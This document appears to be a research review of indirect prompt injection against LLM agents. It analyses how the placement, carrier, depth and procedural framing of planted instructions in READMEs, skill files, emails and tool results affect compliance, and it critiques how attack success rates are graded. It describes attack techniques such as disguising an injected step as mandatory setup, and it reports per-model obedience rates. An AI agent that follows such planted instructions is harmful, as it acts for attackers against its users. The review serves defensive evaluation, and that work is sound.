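# How the placement and framing of injected instructions affect whether LLM agents follow them

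## What an injected instruction is and what about it can vary

An LLM agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it has finished a task. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, such as software maintainers, web page authors and email senders. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker while it works on the user's task. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can edit such content but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the model itself. They note that OWASP, a software-security foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models in 2025 and 2026.

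Whether an agent follows an injected instruction depends partly on the requested action, but also on where the instruction appears, who supposedly sent it and how closely it resembles an ordinary step in the agent's task.

### One run of an agent

Suppose a developer asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, to run a project's tests. As *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes, the program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the developer's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and produces new tokens that form either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

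Here the first call might list the project's files and the second might open README.md, where projects usually explain how to run their tests. The README contains an install command, a test command, and a line that the developer did not write and has never seen. According to that line, an empty file named visited.txt should exist before the tests run. If the agent creates the file, it has followed a stranger's instruction. This is a marker instruction, a harmless injected instruction whose execution is easy to detect. Researchers use such instructions to test obedience without a harmful goal.

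The README text stays in the input after the agent has read it, because each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. A line from the second round is still there in the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

### One sequence, several roles

By the third query, the model's input holds the system prompt, the developer's request, the model's earlier output and the README in a single sequence of tokens. Role markers label each part of the sequence by its source. Bolin gives the order of priority in the initial prompt as system, developer, user, assistant; the result of a tool call enters later as an item of its own type. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and that the model is meant to treat tool outputs as information, not commands.

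No mechanism inside the model enforces that arrangement. An operating system checks permissions before a program writes to a protected file, and the phrasing of the request makes no difference to the check. A language model has nothing comparable between its input and its output. The role markers are more tokens, and they affect the model's behaviour only so far as training has taught it to respond to them. (A harness can limit what the tools are able to do. That contains the damage, but it leaves open which text the model will follow.)

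OpenAI publishes the behaviour it trains its models for in its *Model Spec* (2025), which includes a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was blunter about tool outputs, saying that models should by default treat any instructions inside them "as information rather than instructions to follow". Models can still fail to do this, and Ye and colleagues argue that the cause is role confusion, in which a model infers a text's source from how it sounds.

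The role a text receives depends on how the harness loads it, which has little to do with who wrote it. A coding project may keep a README.md for human readers and an AGENTS.md for machines in the same folder, a distinction drawn in guidance from ROOST, an open-source safety-tools organisation. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Codex CLI inserts AGENTS.md into a user message and that Claude Code does the same with its equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Other project files reach the model only when the agent opens them, as tool output. Yet an outsider who can change the repository may be able to change all of these files, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) accordingly treats README files, AGENTS.md, skill files, source comments and the output of shell commands as untrusted. In Codex CLI, an attacker's line in AGENTS.md therefore arrives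 in a user message, while the same line in the README arrives as tool output, and only if the agent opens the file.

Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that this standing matters, although they studied outdated files rather than attacks. They built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one coding convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Xu and Wu attribute this to the different roles of the file and the code. They may well be right, but their design can't separate role from form, because the file held commands and the code held only examples, and no run put the same command into tool output.

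### The factors a study can vary

The planted line in the README is an injected instruction. Its goal is the action the attacker wants, here creating a file, and its wording is the particular text that expresses that goal. The same goal can have many wordings, which may differ in framing, meaning the claimed sender, the tone and the reason given. One important framing, called a procedural disguise, presents the instruction as an ordinary or required step of the work, such as setup.

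| Factor | Meaning | A change to the README example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The action that the attacker wants | Upload a file instead of creating an empty one |
| Carrier | The file, message, web page or tool field that holds the instruction | Move the line to a source comment |
| Position | The place within the carrier: start, middle or end | Move the line from the top of the README to the bottom |
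| Depth | The step of the run at which the agent meets the instruction | Have the agent open the README last instead of second |
| Claimed sender | The person or body that the text gives as its source | Attribute the line to the user, to the maintainers or to nobody |
| Procedural disguise | Presentation as a step of the work | List the line among the setup steps |
| Wording | One particular text for a given goal and framing | Rephrase the line and change nothing else |
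| User's task | What the user wants from the agent | Ask for a summary of the README instead of a test run |
| Model | The language model that drives the agent | Repeat the run with another model |

Papers divide these up differently and use different terms for them. Guo and colleagues write an injection as I = (c, ℓ) with ℓ = (s, p), where c is the content, s the surface (their word for the carrier) and p the position. Their c therefore includes goal, framing and wording. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, separate the goal from what they call the linguistic wrapper, and they list three further components: the carrier document, the trigger mechanism and execution constraints such as the operating system. Kao and colleagues use "depth" for the number of hyperlinks between the README and the planted text, while Guo and colleagues use "read depth" for the order in which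 the agent reads the carriers, which is much closer to the sense in the table.

The usual outcome measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of all runs in which the agent carries out the injected goal. An agent cannot follow a line that it never read, so the rate mixes obedience with delivery, which means that the agent actually reads the instruction. Conditional ASR counts only the runs with delivery:

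ASR = Pr(delivery) × conditional ASR

If the agent opens the README in 40 of 100 runs and creates the file in 20 of those 40, the ASR is 20% and the conditional ASR is 50%.

Some of the factors have large effects, and they are not always the ones that a study sets out to measure. The goal of the injected instruction is one example. Guo and colleagues put instructions in the README of a coding project that they gave to an agent running GPT-5.4. The conditional ASR was 86% when the goal was to list the project's files, 17% when it was to copy the system's account database and 0% when it was to delete that database. A study that tested only deletion would have missed that the agent sometimes follows instructions in a README.

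The model matters at least as much. With the same fixed text across the carriers of the coding tasks, conditional ASR was 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for GPT-5.4, 0.6% for GPT-5.6 and zero for Claude Opus 5. The harness may account for some of this difference, because the Claude models ran in Anthropic's and the others in OpenAI's.

The user's task also matters, though it is easy to overlook because the attacker does not choose it. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.4's conditional ASR averaged 23.8% when the user set a single task and 10.7% when the user set four or five together. The kind of request matters too. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is harmless but the environment or the result is dangerous. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the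 tasks. When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, attack success rates fell substantially. Many of the dangers in these tasks, such as phishing pages, are not planted instructions, so the 73.0% figure does not measure injection, but the results suggest that a harmful step is harder for a model to catch when the request is innocent.

### Files that an agent is meant to follow

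Some injections are easy to define as violations. If a user wants a summary of the inbox and one email contains a request for a bank transfer, nothing about summarising requires the transfer. READMEs are harder to classify, because a developer who wants the tests run also wants the agent to use the README's install command, and would be annoyed if it refused. The principle that tool output should inform but not command does not settle which lines to act on, since the install command is itself information the agent needs. Judging from the text alone, the line about visited.txt could be another setup step. Xu and Wu observe that agents act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, for example by carrying out the steps suggested in an error message. Similarly, a request to run the tests rarely covers setup, so the agent gets those steps from the README.

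An agent skill is a package built around an instruction file, SKILL.md, with optional scripts and other resources. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents use skills. The harness loads a short description of every installed skill in advance, and the agent uses these descriptions to judge which skills suit the task. When one does, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md as guidance and may run the skill's scripts. A skill is only useful if the agent follows its instructions. Anthropic published the format as an open standard, and Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all support skills. People share skills through public websites and code repositories, so users often install skills written by strangers. The same skill can also affect many tasks, whereas a web page usually matters for only one.

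Kao and colleagues conclude from the README case that agents cannot tell malicious directions from legitimate setup guidance, but this claim is too strong. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model several generations old, and in Guo and colleagues' comparison GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models almost never complied, though Grok 4.6 did in 14.4% of the coding runs in which it read the instruction. However, the fixed text in that comparison posed as a message from the user, not as project setup, so the low rates don't show how the same models would treat a well-disguised setup step. Kao and colleagues also had 15 people review three READMEs each, and none of them identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The participants believed they were checking the documents for clarity, so the result doesn't show what a security reviewer would find.

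### Several changes at once

Jia and colleagues collected malicious skills from public sources and ran them on four agents. Only a small fraction of the planted instructions had their intended effect, and the agents ignored or refused the rest. The researchers attributed the refusals to overt harmful intent and the ignored instructions to a poor fit with the skill's normal workflow. Their own attack, SkillJect, addresses both problems. It puts the instruction at the start of SKILL.md, calls a bundled script a mandatory first step, and fits that step to the work the skill already does. The attack is also adaptive, meaning that it changes the instruction after seeing how the agent responded. It succeeds far more often than plain insertion.

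That result shows that skills are open to attack but not why, because the successful version differs from the plain one in position, procedural disguise, fit to the task and number of attempts. Agents may give extra weight to the opening of a file. Or a "required" step may work equally well at the bottom, or enough rewriting may eventually produce an effective text whatever its framing. Defenders need to know which explanation is right, because a filter that inspects only the first lines of a file is worth having if position matters but nearly worthless if the attack succeeds because of its disguise. The factors are also hard to vary separately. An instruction labelled as the first step reads oddly at the end of a document, so moving it there also weakens its disguise. A README is often among the first files an agent opens, so changing the carrier tends to change the depth too.

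Even a study that changes one thing at a time may not fully separate the effect of an injection's text from that of its carrier. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an old model that complies often enough for differences to show, on goals that were not used to train their attacker. They first moved a fixed text from random carriers to the kinds of carrier that had worked best in training, and conditional ASR rose from 25.6% to 34.7%. When they then replaced the fixed text with the trained attacker's text, it rose to 62.7%. On user tasks that were not used in training, the same two changes raised the rate from 38.8% to 77.1% and then to 81.8%. Changing the text therefore had the larger effect in the first test, but changing the carrier had the larger effect in the second. The attacker had also been trained to write text for the favoured carriers, so part of the gain from its text may depend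 on them. The study did not run that text in random carriers, and measuring this dependence would require a crossed design, in which every text appears in every carrier.

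## Deciding what counts as following the instruction

A crossed design gives a success rate for every combination of text and carrier, but those rates depend on what the researchers count as success. A run of the README example can end in five ways.

| Outcome | In the README example |
|---|---|
| Not delivered | The agent runs the tests without opening the README |
| Ignored | The agent reads the line, does not create visited.txt and never mentions it |
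| Refused | The agent says that the line looks suspicious and that it will not act on it |
| Attempted without success | The agent tries to create the file but lacks permission |
| Carried out | The agent creates the file |

Ignoring and refusing an injection both leave the developer unharmed, but a refusal is better evidence that the model recognised an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections in different carriers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a request to enable remote access, which was planted in a file of sample requests that it opened while writing documentation. Its reasoning described the request as social engineering. When a model ignores an injection, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the attack or may have found the line irrelevant. Ignoring was common in Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, where GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the injections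 that it read but did not carry out, and refused 0.7%.

In terms of these outcomes, with N as the total number of runs, the two success rates are

ASR = N_carried out / N

conditional ASR = N_carried out / (N − N_undelivered)

Researchers call both of these rates "ASR", and they disagree about how to count partial compliance. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 142 Android tasks. Its published rate excludes runs in which the agent never reached the carrier, and it counts partial compliance as success. The paper's counts are detailed enough to calculate the alternative rates, shown here for four of the agents.

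| Agent | Never reached carrier | Carried out | Partly carried out | Published rate | Delivered runs, without partial compliance | All 142 runs, with partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

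Claude looks more vulnerable than GUI-Owl by the published rate, but less vulnerable if only completed attacks count. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, looks much safer over all runs than over those in which it reached the instruction, because in 53 runs it got lost before that point.

Evaluations need to score the user's task separately from the attack. When Chen and colleagues added a safety warning to the system prompt of Qwen3.5, the published attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent also failed the user's task. The number of runs in which it resisted the attack and finished the task rose only from 58 to 60, while the number in which it resisted the attack but failed the task rose from 2 to 20.

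### Checking that the agent read the instruction

Conditional ASR is only as reliable as the test for delivery. Guo and colleagues searched the content that the agent had retrieved for the exact injected text, which is a strong test because it checks what the model received. A record that the agent accessed the file is weaker evidence. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, distinguishes between commands that print a whole file, commands that show only the lines near a match, and edits that change a file without displaying it. For example, an agent that searches the README for the word "test" may never see a line about visited.txt.

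Whether an instruction reaches the model can also change without affecting how often the model obeys. In *SearchInject* (2026), a filter removed the planted instruction from 83 of 104 sets of search results. However, the two small models in the experiment had produced no confirmed success even without the filter, so the filter could not reduce obedience. Of the 1,248 judgments, 48 stayed unresolved, all from four cases whose injected goal was too vague to tell whether the model had met it.

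A study can instead ensure that every run includes the injected instruction, so that the two rates are the same. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent runs and replayed each one on the model under test from the point where the injection appears. The model then continues from a history it might not have produced itself, which can cause unexpected behaviour, according to the report. Replay also doesn't measure how often the model would have reached that point on its own.

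### Scripts, string matches and model judges

The most dependable way to grade a run is usually with a script that checks the final state of the environment, such as whether the file exists or the money has moved. Guo and colleagues graded all their runs with scripts. A script can still attribute to the injection something the agent would have done anyway, so researchers also need control runs without an injection. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks, counted network requests to the attacker's server and found none in 120 control runs. Final-state scripts also can't distinguish an agent that refuses the injected instruction from one that says nothing about it, and they miss failed attempts that leave no trace.

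String matching checks the agent's tool calls instead. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counts a success when a target string, such as the attacker's email address, appears in the arguments of a tool that acts. His first version of the grader also accepted runs in which the string appeared anywhere in the record and the agent called any such tool for any reason. This produced five false successes, which he corrected. The corrected rule can still misclassify runs. Because web search is on his list of tools that act, an agent that looked up the attacker's web address to check whether it was legitimate would count as compromised. The rule would also miss an agent that sent the data but wrote the address in another form.

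A model judge reads the record of the run and decides what happened. It can recognise a paraphrase or a refusal, but it makes its own errors. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, graded the same 14,560 runs with fixed rules and with a model judge. The overall success rates were almost equal, at 5.6% under the rules and 5.3% under the judge, but the judge found partial compliance in 7.3% of runs and the rules in only 2.0%. For obfuscated instructions, success was 13.6% under the rules and about 9% under the judge. Ying and colleagues attribute this gap to runs where the expected string or tool call appeared although the agent had not done what the attacker wanted. A study comparing obfuscated with plain wording would therefore find a larger effect with the rules than with the judge.

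Their results also indicate that a marker the agent only has to print is a poor guide to what it will do with its tools. Three of the 35 goals asked only for a particular string in the agent's answer, and the other 32 required an action such as sending an email. The judge found full success in 35.7% of runs with the first kind of goal and 2.5% with the second. By those figures, the three string goals accounted for more than half of all the successes. The actions were also more harmful, so the need for a tool call may not explain the whole gap. The line about visited.txt is a somewhat better marker because it requires an action.

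Researchers usually defend a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. In *SynChain* (2026), human reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 of 100 runs, and in all four disagreements the judge had wrongly reported a success. The paper reports no evidence of systematic disagreement, based on a significance test (p = 0.125). But with only four disagreements, 0.125 is the lowest value the test can produce, so it could not have detected a bias. *PISmith* (2026) reports agreement on 196 of 200 cases, and all four errors were also false successes, on partial or ambiguous compliance. It concludes that the false-positive rate is at most 2%, but the 200 cases include real successes, which cannot be false positives, so the rate among the failures must be higher.

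Errors of this size hardly matter when the true ASR is 60%, but they matter a lot for recent models. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, a model that never complies would have a measured ASR of 2%, more than three times the conditional ASR that Guo and colleagues measured with scripts for GPT-5.6 on coding tasks.

A judge might also obey the injected text it reads. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a human review of 100 outputs intended partly to rule this out. The paper also found that judges often mistook legitimate one-word answers for the effect of an attack, so it used keyword matching for those tasks. It matched only whole words because looser matching picked up words like "positive" in harmless explanations.

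A sensible compromise is to use scripts when the goal leaves a trace they can check, and a judge for the rest. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a program to check structured properties of tool calls, such as recipients and exact values, and its automatic scores matched human annotation in 97.2% of judgments. Chen and colleagues send only the ambiguous runs to a judge, which agreed with people in 92.1% of 76 cases. That figure is probably lower than the others partly because the judge did not see the easy cases.

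Every method requires a decision about how much compliance is enough. The judge in *Divide and Inject* (2026) accepts the right action even if the content matches only loosely, but doesn't accept merely reading the instruction. *ASPI* (2026) accepts concrete evidence that the agent carried out part of the goal and treats ambiguous runs as failures. *LivePI* (2026) handles this better by asking the judge separately whether the agent followed the instruction and whether it achieved the goal, so readers can apply either standard.

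### How much of the depth effect is exposure

Rashidi's experiments show what happens when a study reports only the first of the two rates. He wrote 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tools, such as finding a file, reading it and writing a note. In Study 1 he planted an instruction in the result of one of the first five tool calls and ran each task once at each depth, using GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. All the planted instructions claimed authority (Study 3 compared other framings), and control runs without an injection produced no successes.

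ASR fell from 60% at depth 1 to zero at depths 4 and 5, and Rashidi concludes that depth is the dominant risk factor. He also records how many runs ended before the agent made enough tool calls to reach the instruction, which affects how the drop in ASR should be interpreted.

| Depth | Carried out | Unread | Read | ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 60% | 12/18 = 67% |
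| 2 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 20% | 4/7 = 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 10% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0% | 0/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0% | 0/1 |

In one task, the user asks which meetings they have this week. When the injected instruction was in the second tool's result (depth 2), the agent checked the calendar, answered the question and stopped. It never called the second tool, so it never saw the instruction. Thirteen of the 20 runs at depth 2 ended this way.

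If the agent had obeyed the instructions it read as often at depth 2 as at depth 1, ASR would still have fallen to 0.35 × 0.67 = 23%, close to the 20% that Rashidi observed. Nearly all of the drop between these two depths therefore comes from the agent reading the instruction less often. The agent read the instruction in seven runs at both depth 2 and depth 3, so the drop between those depths comes entirely from the agent obeying less often, but it amounts to two runs. Rashidi hypothesizes that earlier harmless results may make the agent more resistant to later instructions, but he also lists other explanations.

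The results at depths 4 and 5 provide almost no evidence about whether the agent obeys injected instructions. Every task had a three-tool sequence, so the agent could reach those depths only by making calls the task did not need. It did so in five of 40 runs and complied in none of them. An agent with a task that required five calls might behave quite differently.

Even the conditional rates are less reliable than they look. Rashidi inferred delivery from the number of tool calls, but at least once the agent called the third tool out of order and encountered the instruction earlier than the count implied. He also found a bug that kept the instruction out of the tool result in five combinations of task and depth. The bug affected tools that take actions, which come only second or third in his task list, so all the missing injections were at depths 2 and 3. If he counted the instruction as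 delivered in any of those runs, the conditional rates for those depths are too low. Searching the tool results for the injected text, as Guo and colleagues did, would have caught both problems.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, which never carried out the injected goal. At depth 1, it made no tool calls in nine of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the instruction. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not comply. Rashidi argues that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced it to use tools. His own data suggest otherwise, because about seven of those 11 runs would have succeeded at GPT-4o-mini's rate for runs with at least one tool call. The results at greater depths are much less informative. Only six of Haiku's 120 runs, controls included, had more than two tool calls, so at depths 3 to 5 it had usually finished before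 reaching the instruction.

These runs also show the limits of a category like "resisted", which Rashidi uses for every run in which the agent encountered the instruction and did not comply. He gives one Haiku run as an example of explicit rejection, but in that run the model reported that its audit was complete and never mentioned the instruction. It could have rejected the instruction or not acted on it for some other reason.

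In Study 4 Rashidi varied the maximum number of turns. His results table gives an ASR at depth 1 of 60%, 60% and 65% for limits of three, five and seven turns, and he concludes that the limit makes no difference. In the figure that summarises his design, however, he reports 10%, 65% and 65% and says that the lowest limit blocks the attack. The table is probably correct, because the abstract and the outcome counts agree with it, but only the raw data could confirm this. Either way, the study is a weak test of turn limits, because most of the tasks needed so few calls that a limit of three would rarely have interrupted them.

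### What conditioning costs

Conditional ASR is not enough on its own to compare placements, because placement also affects whether the instruction is delivered, and so which runs the rate covers. At depth 1, Rashidi's conditional rate of 67% covers 18 of the 20 tasks. At depth 2, the rate of 57% covers only the seven tasks in which the agent made a second call, and three of the four successes came from tasks about reading files. The difference between the two rates could therefore reflect the change in tasks as well as the change in depth.

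In the four file tasks, the attack succeeded in two at depth 1 and three at depth 2, so the later placement did slightly better, unlike in the full set of 20. Four tasks are far too few to establish a reversal, but they show that the average over all 20 can mislead about tasks in which the agent can reach both placements.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates of the specialised screen-operating agents largely to failures before the agent reaches the carrier, but their published rate already excludes those failures. The comparison is therefore between the 89 tasks in which MAI-UI-8B reached the carrier and the 130 in which Gemini 3 Pro did, and the 89 may well be easier. MAI-UI-8B may also lack the skill to finish an attack that it has started to follow. The published rate cannot separate these possibilities from real resistance.

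Studies should therefore report both rates, along with the number of undelivered runs. ASR measures the risk in a particular deployment, which is lower when the agent doesn't read everything. Conditional ASR better reflects how the model treats an instruction it has read. The fairest test of whether placement changes obedience either uses only tasks in which the agent reads the instruction under every placement, or uses replay to hold delivery constant.

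### Sanitising only the first tool result

In Rashidi's Study 1, 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred at depth 1. He concludes that a defender who sanitises only the first tool result would cover 67% of successes, with an amount of work that does not grow with the length of the run. But the 67% depends on his decision to run the same number of attacks at each of five depths. It could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many he ran at depth 1.

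A real attacker would adapt to the filter. Even if the filter worked perfectly, which Rashidi did not test, an attacker who moved the instruction from the first result to the second would still succeed in 20% of runs, down from 60%. One who planted it in both the second and third results could succeed in up to five of the 20 tasks, or 25%, if the two copies did not interfere with each other. That is still a reduction, but it comes from tasks that usually end after one tool call. On the file tasks, an attacker who moved the instruction to the second result would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 50% at the first result without the filter.

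Rashidi makes much the same point when he considers an attacker who adapts the injection's depth, and he recommends sanitising the second result as well when the agent reads files. But this only helps if the attacker cannot move the injection to the third result. In a coding task with hundreds of tool calls, the first two results are a very small part of what the agent reads.

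## Choosing the file, message or field that carries the instruction

Rashidi varied when the agent meets an injected instruction, but attackers more often choose where to put it, for example in a README, a support ticket or a restaurant review. Guo and colleagues put the same text into 36 such carriers and found that GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. They call this the trust region effect, because agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their environment more than others. The effect is large in their coding tests but comes almost entirely from two of the seven goals. The carriers rank differently in studies with other models, texts and user requests.

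### Three testbeds and one text

Comparing carriers fairly requires tasks in which the agent reads several of them. Guo and colleagues built 30 such tasks, mostly by joining shorter tasks from existing benchmarks.

| Testbed | User tasks | Carriers | Injected goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10, each with two to five programming jobs | 19 files | 7 |
| Tool use | 10, each with six to eight errands in banking, travel, Slack and office work | 13 fields, such as reviews and calendar entries | 12 |
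| Workflow | 10, each across several work applications | 4: a GitHub review comment, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket | 5 |

Guo and colleagues chose carriers that an agent would normally read. For coding, they ran every task three times without an injection and kept the files that the agent opened in all three runs. In each injected run, they planted one instruction at the start, middle or end of one carrier. They kept the text around the goal the same throughout. Their rates below are conditional attack success rates (ASRs).

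The user's request probably also helped the injection reach the agent. Every coding request begins by asking the agent to look over the project and skim the relevant files, "including any setup, requirements, or documentation you come across". A developer who only asks the agent to run the tests doesn't direct it to documentation, so the README's advantage could be smaller in ordinary use.

### Documentation against code

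These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the coding tasks:

| Goal | README | TODO | Code files | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all the project's files | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add a database function with a security flaw | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account database | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a discriminatory selection function | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Redefine a common command so that it deletes files | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
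| Delete the account database | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fetch a web page and follow its instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two goals produce nearly all of the difference. Over the other five, the simple average is 2.1% for the two documentation files and 2.6% for code and data files. This is partly a floor effect, since the choice of file can't affect the result if GPT-5.4 won't delete the account database no matter which file contains the instruction.

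For the discriminatory function the order reverses, with code files at 10% and the README at 0%. This may be chance, because if each combination of ten tasks and three positions ran once, the README had only 30 runs per goal, and zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The README's lead on the first two goals is far too large to be chance.

Listing files and adding a helper function may have succeeded because they seemed like chores that belonged in a README or TODO file. But the discriminatory function is also a programming chore, and it hardly ever succeeded from the documentation.

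The comparison doesn't separate the effect of file type from the effect of location. The README and TODO files sit at the top of the project, while the other carriers sit in subfolders, and the researchers counted Markdown notes in those subfolders as data files. They did check whether the number of programming jobs in the task or the length of the file explained the difference. Documentation had a higher success rate whether the task contained one job or several. Longer files had slightly lower success rates, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.34, p = 0.22), and with only 15 files the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

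Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, found that an injected instruction worked more often from source code than from a README. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to explain unfamiliar projects. On the same ten projects, an instruction to run a planted script had an ASR of 38% from source files two folders down and 25.7% from the README. These figures come from separate experiments, and a further README experiment gave lower rates, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, they don't support a general rule that agents are more likely to follow instructions in documentation.

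Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) compares attacks on different parts of a skill package. Attacks in the supporting code succeeded most often overall, but attacks in the instructions succeeded most often against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.4 result fits Guo and colleagues' finding for the same model.

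### Work applications and web content

In the workflow tests, GPT-5.4 rarely followed the injected instructions. The most successful goal was to spread a phishing notice, which succeeded in 23% of runs when the instruction was in the GitHub comment, 17% in the Slack message, 9% in the wiki page and none in the Jira ticket. No other combination of goal and carrier exceeded 7%.

The tool-use results have higher rates, but they come from GPT-4o:

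| Carrier | Office goals | Slack goals | Banking goals | Travel goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | 64% | 62% | 55% | 61% |
| Local files and transaction notes | 48% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| Calendar entries | 49% | 40% | 42% | 37% |
| Emails | 26% | 32% | 36% | 19% |
| Cloud drive documents | 50% | 25% | 13% | 28% |

Web pages and reviews rank first for every group of goals, but the order of the rest depends on the goal. Cloud drive documents rank second for office goals and last for banking goals, perhaps because one of the office goals is to delete a file from that drive.

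The email row comes entirely from one carrier, a message posing as a Facebook notification, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is less likely to follow instructions in email generally. Two other studies found higher ASRs for email than for web content. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, report average ASRs of 69.4% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. They made the emails appear to come from trusted senders and refined the text separately for each carrier, so their ranking reflects the wording as well as the carrier.

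*LivePI* comes closer to a matched comparison. It adapted the same ten wordings and five goals to an email, a local to-do list and a tutorial posted on GitHub. Email had a higher ASR than the tutorial for four of the five models, and the tutorial had the higher ASR for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ASR for the to-do list ranged from 0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% with GLM-5. However, the user's request also differed. For the to-do list, the user asked the agent to complete the items in order, which comes close to authorising whatever the list contains. For email, the user asked it to check the latest messages and reply.

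Injection success can also differ between fields on a single page. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on one test site came from the "About" section of user profiles. That could mean the model follows instructions in this section more readily, or only that it reads the section more often.

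### Start, middle and end

Guo and colleagues also compared positions within the carriers and concluded that the end is consistently the most effective.

| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The coding difference is negligible. Even with a thousand runs at each position, chance would produce a gap of 0.4 points or more between start and end about four times in five. The workflow rates more than double from start to end, but if every combination ran once, each position had at most 200 runs, so the increase amounts to about half a dozen successes. Only the tool-use result is convincing, and it comes from GPT-4o. The best position may also depend on the wording, since Day and colleagues found that changing the format reversed the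 ranking of positions.

### The order in which the agent reads

Changing the carrier also tends to change the depth, so Guo and colleagues tested the effect of reading order on one workflow task. They wrote 24 versions of the user's request, one for each order of the four carriers, and ran every version with every carrier, goal and position, for 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4.

The conditional attack success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the carrier first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% at the three later positions. The rate was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira. The researchers note that the confidence intervals for the four positions overlap and conclude that the carrier matters more than the reading order.

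But the intervals for the carriers overlap too. Slack's is 4.7% to 10.1% and Jira's is 0.4% to 4.8%. Those two probably do differ, but the data are too imprecise to rank the others, and the spread between carriers (5.5 points) isn't much larger than the spread between depths (3.3 points). Delivery may also have been uneven, since the width of Jira's interval implies that the agent read the instruction there in only about 150 of 360 runs.

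A bigger limitation is that the test left out the coding tasks, where the carrier effect is strongest. In those tasks, the request to look over the project first probably leads the agent to read the README and TODO files before most of the code, so depth could account for some of the 2.6-fold difference. Repeating the test on a coding task, with some requests that send the agent to the code first, would show whether it does.

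### Ignored or refused

In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o almost never refused an injection. GPT-5.4, which is much more resistant, refused 33.2% of the instructions it read but did not carry out, and ignored the rest.

Refusal was also rare across the 19 models in *INFUSE*, but not in every study. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks found hidden in text on GitHub. The stronger of the five models tested resisted by refusing or by pointing out the injection. In 24 runs, for example, Claude Sonnet completed the user's task and pointed out the injection. Each model faced each attack only once, with mock tools.

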